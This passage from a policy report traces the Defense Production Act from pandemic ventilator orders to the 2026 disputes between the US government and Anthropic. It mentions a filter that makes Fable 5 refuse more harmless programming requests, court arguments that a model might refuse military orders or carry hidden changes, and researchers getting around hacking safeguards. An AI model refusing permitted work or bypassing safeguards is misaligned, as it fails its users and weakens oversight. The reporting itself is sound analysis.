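Seventy-three is few compared with the Defense Department's 300,000 or so ratings a year, but some of these orders were very large. By the end of September 2020 agencies had put ratings on 25 contracts for medical supplies, with an initial value of $3.3 billion. Nine were for about 181,000 ventilators, and twelve for about 889 million N95 and similar respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out small particles. Two partnerships with carmakers, GM with Ventec and Ford with General Electric, were to build 44% of the ventilators. An official told GAO that most of the ventilators had arrived by 30 September, but the health department did not provide detailed delivery records.

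Domestic production of N95 respirators rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021. Four government-funded projects accounted for just over 50 million of the increase, or about a fifth. Manufacturers' own investments also contributed. Rated orders for more than 800 million respirators may have encouraged those investments by guaranteeing sales, but GAO did not separate that effect from the effect of ordinary demand, which was very high.

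Most of the money for new factories and equipment did not depend on the DPA. The Defense Department reported 60 projects to expand production, worth about $3.1 billion, and only six of them, worth about $200 million, used Title III. Congress had given the department $1 billion for DPA purchases in response to the pandemic, and it planned to spend $687 million of that on defence companies in financial distress, mainly in aviation, space, shipbuilding and microelectronics.

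Most companies that GAO interviewed or surveyed said the ratings had helped them get materials sooner. Of the six companies with funded expansion projects, five said the money let them expand faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have invested without it. The companies in the sample had received government contracts or money, and GAO warned that its results could not be generalized to all suppliers.

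At the time, people outside the government could not easily tell how much the Act was being used. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, from spring 2020, found only six public announcements of DPA actions and called the full extent of its use unclear. GAO found that the federal procurement database identified only four of the 25 rated contracts as rated. A government can therefore use compulsory powers on a large scale with little public trace, so a lack of announcements about AI companies would be weak evidence that no rated orders exist.

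### Did the government act too late?

*Defense Production Act could help amid coronavirus, even as President Trump resists* (Gittleson, 2020) reported on 25 March that the delay had drawn criticism from both parties. The medical community had also urged Trump to use the Act. The nine days between the first order and the GM memorandum meet most of the conditions for a power left unused despite need. Trump had made the required findings, people directly exposed to the shortage had asked for action, and states and local governments were asking FEMA for far more respirators and gloves than the country could supply.

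It is harder to show that using the power during those nine days would have reduced the harm by much. New production takes weeks or months to build up, so an order on 18 March would probably have delivered ventilators about nine days sooner. By the autumn the health department was reducing two of its ventilator contracts because demand had fallen. Gittleson's experts thought compulsion could jump-start domestic production but that global constraints might limit how quickly it helped.

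The charge is stronger for the period before March. The Act does not require a declared emergency, so agencies could have placed rated orders for masks in January or February. GAO had recommended in 2008 that agencies consider putting ratings in advance on contracts for items they were likely to need. The health department told GAO that it had not done so because it could buy what it needed on the ordinary market.

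Health officials also knew little about the Act. The government had already used it in a civilian disaster, for food and housing after Hurricane Maria in 2017, AP noted. But when the health department ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion in August 2019, participants weren't clear on how the DPA applied to medical shortages. When Covid-19 arrived, three of the department's 20 contracting officers had used Title I before, and none had received formal training in it. FEMA's DPA office had four full-time staff. The head of the government's supply chain group told GAO that the pandemic had caught the government off guard and that it had been trying to catch up ever since.

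These weaknesses lasted well beyond 2020. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) found that companies with rated orders did not always understand that they had to pass the priority on to their suppliers, and that FEMA had not collected and shared what agencies had learned from their Title III investments.

One of three replies from defenders of Trump's caution was that companies were already producing what was needed. The GM case supports this. GM had announced hours before the memorandum that it would go ahead with converting an Indiana plant, according to Law360's *Trump Wields Wartime Law For GM To Make Ventilators* (2020). Bloomberg News' *Trump orders GM to make ventilators under Cold War-era act* (2020) reported that the company was within weeks of starting production. In his *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order* (2020), Trump said that talks with GM had been productive but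 also that "GM was wasting time".

But the Act can also help willing companies, so the fact that "no one has said NO" was not a good reason to hold back. A ventilator has hundreds of parts, and a company that is eager to build one can still face a long wait for valves. The law firm Haynes Boone explained that the action of 2 April would help manufacturers by putting their orders for parts first. A company told GAO that it had used its rating in this way to get meltblown fabric, the filter material in N95 respirators, from its supplier.

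Another reply, with better evidence, was that priority orders disrupt other supplies. Ventilators and respirators both need meltblown fabric, and a health official told GAO that more than ten companies with rated orders had been trying to buy it at the same time. A rating does little when all the competing orders are rated, so officials had to help the companies find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric. One vaccine manufacturer warned that the ratings could reduce supplies for other lifesaving medicines such as seasonal flu vaccine. Agencies also discussed whether ratings for hospital oxygen would leave water treatment plants and space launch sites short. The White House task force had asked for a "tailored approach" partly to limit such disruption.

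The fabric problem applies to AI too, because developers and cloud providers buy many of the same chips. Several agencies could place rated orders for computing capacity in the same crisis and end up competing with each other.

Trump offered the third reply, that the threat of compulsion made companies act. He said of GM, "They didn't agree and now they do agree" (Lucas 2020, *Trump Compels GM to Build More Ventilators for Coronavirus Response*). GM announced its plan before Trump signed the memorandum, so the timing does not prove his claim. GM may have expected an order and moved first, but it also had ordinary commercial and public relations reasons to help. Other companies were making similar plans though they had received no order, and the record does not show which of them would have held back without the threat.

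The Act did least where the United States had almost no factories to give orders to. A rated order can quickly redirect existing capacity, but building new capacity takes money and time. In September 2020, months after the first orders, FEMA still had open requests from states and other governments for 149 million nitrile gloves, nearly all of which came from abroad. By the end of that month the government had funded one project to expand domestic glove production. Between May and September 2021 it agreed to ten more for nitrile gloves and their raw materials, which it expected to add about 1.5 billion gloves a month by September 2024.

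The pandemic provides little evidence of how the Act would work against a company that refuses, because most companies that received rated orders sold, or were preparing to sell, what the government wanted. In a February 2026 article on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, AP quoted a lawyer at Vanderbilt University who said that the Act had never been used to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

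### Lending supercomputers to researchers

While Trump was holding back from the DPA, a group led by IBM was arranging emergency access to computing without any legal order. On 22 March, the day of his remarks about nationalisation, Trump announced the resulting Covid-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free use of supercomputers and cloud computing.

*The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), written by several of the consortium's organisers, describes how it was set up. IBM began discussing the idea on 11 and 12 March 2020, and on 17 March its head of research, Dario Gil, took it to Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer. The website opened on 23 March and the first proposal arrived the next day. The first project started on 26 March, nine days after Gil approached the White House.

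The founding members from industry were IBM, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The other founding members were the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the White House science office. The Energy Department's laboratories had the two most powerful supercomputers in the world at the time. Nvidia, Intel and AMD joined later, along with members in Japan, South Korea, Britain, Switzerland and Sweden, and membership reached 43.

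The members accepted a simple statement of intent rather than a formal legal agreement. It committed them to provide computing and expertise at no cost and at their own risk, without liability to each other and without trying to influence or restrict one another.

The Consortium grew from more than 300 petaflops to more than 600. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Its machines included about 50,000 graphics processors, which AI developers also use. When the total stood at 483 petaflops, the Department of Energy estimated that the resources would have cost more than $1 billion commercially. The AI company in the earlier example of a rated order had 100,000 chips, about twice as many as the whole Consortium, and they were probably much faster.

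Researchers applied through a system that the National Science Foundation already used for about 2,000 requests a year, which is a large part of why the Consortium could start so fast. Scientific reviewers judged each proposal on five points:

- its potential benefit to the Covid-19 response
- whether the technical approach was feasible
- whether it needed high-performance computing
- the team's experience with such computing
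- how much computing it would require

A separate committee of members who were providing machines matched approved projects to computers. Applicants could ask for a particular system. The host then had to give the team access under its own rules, and this was the only step at which anyone signed an agreement. The organisers had expected this step to be slow, but it usually took a day or two.

The Consortium received 50 proposals by 15 April and 100 by 9 May, and eventually supported more than 115 projects. A University of Tennessee team searched for drugs that might block the virus, and two of the compounds it identified went into clinical trials. A Duke University team modelled airflow so that doctors could split one ventilator between patients with different lungs, and used the results to apply for emergency authorisation.

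Brase and colleagues call the Consortium's near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Work on patient care could have saved lives most directly, but it was less successful than basic research. They suggest this was because medical teams had less experience with supercomputers, rules restricted the use of patient data, and the Consortium had weak links to front-line responders. Without formal agreements, the Consortium could support only open, publishable work, which probably kept out some companies developing treatments.

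The pandemic work also delayed other scientific projects and greatly increased the workload of the staff involved, as the White House's National Science and Technology Council acknowledges in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021).

The Consortium is good evidence that a government can get a lot of computing quickly by asking. Members volunteered within days, so the government didn't need to compel them. But the request was easy to accept because the members kept control of their machines, the work was popular and the commitment was temporary. A government that wanted a company's newest chips for months, or wanted to use a model in a way that the developer opposed, would be asking for much more.

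### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

Officials wanted to be able to repeat the Consortium's success without having to improvise again. In December 2020 the White House science office asked for ideas about a permanent version and received seven responses. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published its blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve in October 2021.

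The Reserve was modeled on the Merchant Marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, civilian ships and aircraft that the military can call on in a crisis. Airlines in the air fleet commit planes in advance and in return can compete for government business in peacetime. The Reserve would similarly have made agreements with computing providers before an emergency, with payment or extra capacity as an incentive. Such agreements fall between volunteering and compulsion, because a provider consents at the start and is then obliged to help in a crisis.

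The blueprint leaves open how firm that obligation would be. It refers to volunteers and to providers who "opt in", but also says the Reserve would need a commitment to supply a much larger share of each system during emergencies. In its response, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a founding member of the Consortium, said providers should not be able to opt out if their resources matched an identified need.

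The blueprint left it to a program office to write criteria for activating and deactivating the Reserve, drawing on scenarios such as pandemics, hurricanes, chemical spills and space missions in trouble. When a crisis met the criteria, the office would have sought approval for activation from a separate federal body. It could also have requested activation for a crisis that nobody had planned for. The plan did not require a presidential declaration of emergency for activation.

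The Council estimated $2 million a year for the program office and another $2 million for software to connect the different systems. The largest cost would have been spare capacity, at about 20% of what an agency spends on computing each year. The Council also wanted at least one exercise a year.

The government never built the Reserve beyond a pilot office. In August 2024 twenty experts, mostly from federal agencies, met to discuss how it might respond to a gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in Washington State. Cohen and Patel (2024) described the Reserve as "not yet an operational entity" in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*. Participants had not settled how serious a crisis should be to activate it. They noted that FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect, too many to activate the Reserve for each, but they didn't want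 to wait for another event on the scale of Covid-19. They also disagreed about whether the Reserve should help only with research or also with operations such as planning evacuations.

The main obstacle was legal authority. Participants thought agencies could solve the technical problems of sharing computers fairly quickly, but that getting permission to share them could take months, even in a crisis, and might require legislation or a presidential order. They listed the DPA among the laws that might help after a volcanic eruption. They also noted that the Consortium had wound down naturally as applications dwindled, but that a permanent body would need a plan for ending its operations.

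NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists only that exercise and a March 2025 workshop as activities for the pilot on its website. *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), a summary from the same month by IDA, the research institute that ran the exercise, still described the Reserve's focus and scope as undetermined. In a new emergency, officials who needed more computing power than the government owned would have to rent it, ask for volunteers again or place a rated order.

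## The Pentagon's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the DPA to make Anthropic supply models that the Pentagon was already using. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what the Pentagon could do with the models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account, and the parties mostly did not dispute the facts it sets out.

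### The two refusals

Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy. The version for the Pentagon's platforms was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also worried that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing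 law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). After that, letting Anthropic keep its usage limits would have required an exception to a general rule.

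The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier would have a say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin noted that Michael had identified nothing Anthropic did to stop it. Amodei also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

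### The meeting and the deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute Heck's account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

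Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or the Pentagon might invoke the DPA, designate Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Only the second measure would have been an access order.

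Amodei replied in a public statement on 26 February, accepting that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But Amodei argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses are beyond what it can do safely and reliably. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### What the government did instead

At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He wrote that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply if it was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said that no company doing business with the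 military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Neither post mentioned the DPA. Under both, Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon during the phase-out, as an access order would have required, but neither cited a law for this. Amodei had already offered to help with a handover, so the government did not have to test whether it could enforce continued supply.

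On the same day, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration told agencies it was suspending Anthropic's models on a shared government AI service. The Treasury and others followed the next week. These were a customer's decisions to stop buying, not cut-off orders. Hegseth's ban on contractors was closer to a cut-off order, because he told private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic even for work unrelated to the military.

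On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the government keep risky suppliers out of sensitive computer systems. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product to disrupt its use.

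The 2018 Act normally requires an agency to notify the supplier and hear its response before acting. The head of the agency can postpone both steps after finding that an urgent national security interest requires it. Hegseth made that finding, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. So the government used a kind of emergency power against Anthropic that needs only an official's finding.

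There was little evidence of urgency. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 2 March, Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation under Section 3252, which described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable national security threat. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

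There is no sign that the government invoked the DPA against Anthropic. In August, six months after the ultimatum, Lin described the Act only as something Hegseth had threatened to use. Records of DPA orders are incomplete enough that an order to some other company could go unnoticed. But Anthropic was suing the government in two courts over this dispute and would have had good reason to challenge an order against it.

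This is also not a clear case of a government leaving a power unused when it was needed. It was debatable whether the legal conditions for using the Act were met, and the Pentagon had other suppliers and six more months of Claude, so it is hard to identify a harm that an order would have reduced.

### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 Act must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin's court in San Francisco heard the other claims.

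On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

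By the summer the government had given up much of its original case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not access it, see users' prompts or switch it off, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. It also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

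On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin wrote that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing and had retaliated against it for its public criticism. Anthropic lost one claim, which relied on the 1952 steel seizure case and argued that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. A president's order telling agencies what not to buy is harder to object to than the seizure of a steel mill, and Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

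In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority decided that training restrictions into a model counts as "manipulating" it, and that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its terms through training, the Pentagon reasonably worried that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

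The majority also found that the Pentagon had failed to follow the Act's advance-notice procedures but treated this as a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That weakens the notice requirement the next time an agency claims urgency.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the law was meant for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority's reading would make a contractor either accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

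The two courts applied different statutes, so their readings of "supply chain risk" can both stand. Their views on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas pointed out, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Lin pointed out that the usage limits had also been in place for two years without causing trouble. In late February Anthropic rejected the demand and publicly criticised it in the same statement, so the timing cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the government. Lin had better evidence in the officials' own words. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised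 the risk. But the memo also listed the contract terms, and Hegseth's post was mostly about access.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a settlement. Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, and Lin's permanent injunction blocks the rest.

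### What a DPA order could have demanded

No court has decided whether Hegseth could have carried out the other threat. Rozenshtein argued the day after the meeting that the answer would depend on what the government asked for.

The government could have demanded priority access to Claude as Anthropic already sold it. This would have been an ordinary rated order, and the legal authority for it is well established. But it would not have helped Hegseth, because the Pentagon was not waiting for access and Anthropic's restrictions would still have applied.

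Hegseth more likely wanted the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this is an existing product on new terms, since the weights and capabilities would be identical. Facts that emerged in court strengthen this argument. Lin found that the usage policy on the Pentagon's systems was "purely contractual" and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The company had also loosened the policy for the Pentagon before and was willing to loosen it further, which makes it harder to argue that the policy is part of Claude. Anthropic's best answer is that it had never dropped the last two limits for the Pentagon, so the government would be demanding something the company does not sell.

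Anthropic might also have rejected a rated order on the ground that it does not supply the item, or that the Pentagon would not meet its regular terms of sale. The second ground seems to fit well, because the dispute was about the Pentagon rejecting Anthropic's terms. The government could reply that "terms of sale or payment" means matters such as price and delivery. It could also have the Commerce Department override a rejection on either ground.

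Anthropic would then have to rely on the Act itself. Agencies including FEMA have argued that they can make companies accept contracts for things the companies do not ordinarily make. Baker, whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. The major questions doctrine, which makes courts wary of vast powers drawn from vague text, supports Baker's reading. But the DPA clearly authorises some compulsion, so the doctrine would probably help Anthropic less than it would under a statute that never mentions compulsion.

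The government's strongest argument is probably the allocation power. The president can attach "conditions" to an allocation, and one of them might be that the Pentagon can use the model for anything lawful. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government, while Charlie Bullock, who has written about how the DPA applies to AI, said neither side had a "slam dunk".

Anthropic could argue that the allocation power is for sharing out scarce goods. The government used it in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and the Pentagon was not short of Claude. However, the Act requires scarcity only for control of the general civilian market, so history supports this objection more than the text does. Baker found that the government has barely used the power since the Korean War, so a court would have little precedent to rely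 on.

The most extreme demand would have been that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. The government could cite the Act's definition of services, which includes the development of critical technology. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Anthropic would have to do new work to make it.

After its victory in the D.C. Circuit, the government may find it harder to settle for changing only the contract. It won by arguing that Anthropic's restrictions are in the model as well as the contract, so Claude might refuse an order in combat. If so, deleting two clauses would not give the Pentagon a model it could rely on. The Pentagon would need a retrained model, which is the demand with the weakest legal basis.

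The closest comparison for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, including by writing custom software. The government relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders to fill gaps in their procedures. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which Congress wrote to compel production. Rozenshtein still thinks the Apple cases are instructive, because judges may be reluctant to make a company build something at odds with its product.

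Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question that courts have not settled. If a developer's choices about how a model behaves are editorial, an order to remove the restrictions would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. Both 2026 rulings concerned punishment for what Anthropic had said publicly, so neither decided whether training a model is speech. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not oblige the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered risky. That reasoning would not help the government defend a DPA order, which would force a contract on the company.

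A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest, because refusing is a crime, and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

### Can a supplier be both a risk and essential?

In one meeting, Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic because it was dangerous and to compel it because it was necessary. Lin treated this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, and Rozenshtein also found the two positions hard to reconcile.

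The Pentagon's two threats are less contradictory than they look. Suppose only one company makes a certain valve, and it insists on approving how the navy uses each one. The navy needs the company, but depending on it is a risk. The navy could sensibly consider either forcing the company to drop the condition or finding another supplier. The D.C. Circuit understood the Pentagon's problem with Claude in roughly this way.

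The defence does not work for Section 3252, which requires a risk from an adversary. If Hegseth had believed that Anthropic might secretly poison its models, forcing the company to supply them for autonomous weapons would have been reckless.

The government's later behaviour also fits a quarrel over terms better than a fear of sabotage. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. That is weak evidence, because replacing software takes time. The government's adoption of a new Anthropic model is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. In April, news reports cited by Lin described the National Security Agency and NASA deploying Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". By November, Michael said,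 the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities.

### Whether the threat worked

Baker has argued that merely having a power available can be enough to get a result through consultation. Rozenshtein applied this to the ultimatum, writing that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change behaviour.

The threat did not work on Anthropic, which refused within two days. It is also unlikely to explain why other AI companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth raised the DPA with Anthropic on 24 February, and the next day Rozenshtein described reports that other leading companies had agreed to the terms for unclassified work and that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed for classified work. These companies may have wanted the contracts or had no objection to the terms.

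OpenAI's motives are less clear. It announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. By then it had seen how the government treated a company that refused, but it also had a chance to replace a competitor. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

Hegseth may have weakened the DPA threat by also threatening to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A government that says it has many other vendors has little reason to compel one of them. A DPA order would also have needed Anthropic's cooperation and put an almost untested part of the Act before a judge, whereas the government could make the designation without the company's help. GM was already preparing to build ventilators when Trump ordered it to in 2020, but Anthropic objected to the use itself and was prepared to lose the contract.

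The designation may put more pressure on the next company than the DPA threat put on Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and the company estimated that those actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the courts let them stand. Lin's injunction prevented much of that, and in November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on defence work might find it much harder to refuse.

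## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Pentagon never carried out its February threat to use the DPA against Anthropic, but in June the Commerce Department gave the company a binding order under export control law. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours the company had withdrawn both models from every customer. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

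### From a licence requirement to a full withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

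The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required a licence "until further notice", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which News Times reprinted from Bloomberg. The requirement covered users abroad and "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's note *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

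Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the full withdrawal may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the practical problem was real, since many American companies that use the models employ foreign nationals. When Lutnick later restored access for selected American organisations, he had to exempt their foreign employees expressly.

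### The stated concern and Anthropic's objection

In the letter, Lutnick referred to the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but he gave no evidence for it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against its use in hacking.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. On this account, which Rozenshtein summarises, the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later tested other models, including weaker ones of its own and two from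 OpenAI, and found they could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. The company also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive. One news report, based on a single source, suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. This fear would fit the letter's references to military intelligence and help explain why the order covered a model that the public could not use, but there is little evidence for it.

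Anthropic obeyed the order and objected to it publicly the same evening. It argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release by any frontier developer. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

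On 14 June more than 80 security specialists, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. A researcher who had reviewed the Amazon findings called the order "an own goal" for national defence, according to *The Fable Fiasco*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff talked to officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to the company's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the letter did not mention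 Fable 5. For four days, the public could not use Fable 5 even though selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government's main concern was who the users were.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, he said he was lifting the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to:

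- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises. It would give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test them before release. It would also notify officials quickly of serious weaknesses, provide staff and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued existing work, and it isn't clear how much of it Lutnick had asked for. On the day, Fox Business' *Trump administration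 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that nobody outside the talks could tell which changes had persuaded him. Still, although the government had issued only a cut-off order, it ended the month with promises of early access to models and a share of a developer's computing power, which an access order might demand.

The company also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

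### Users in allied countries

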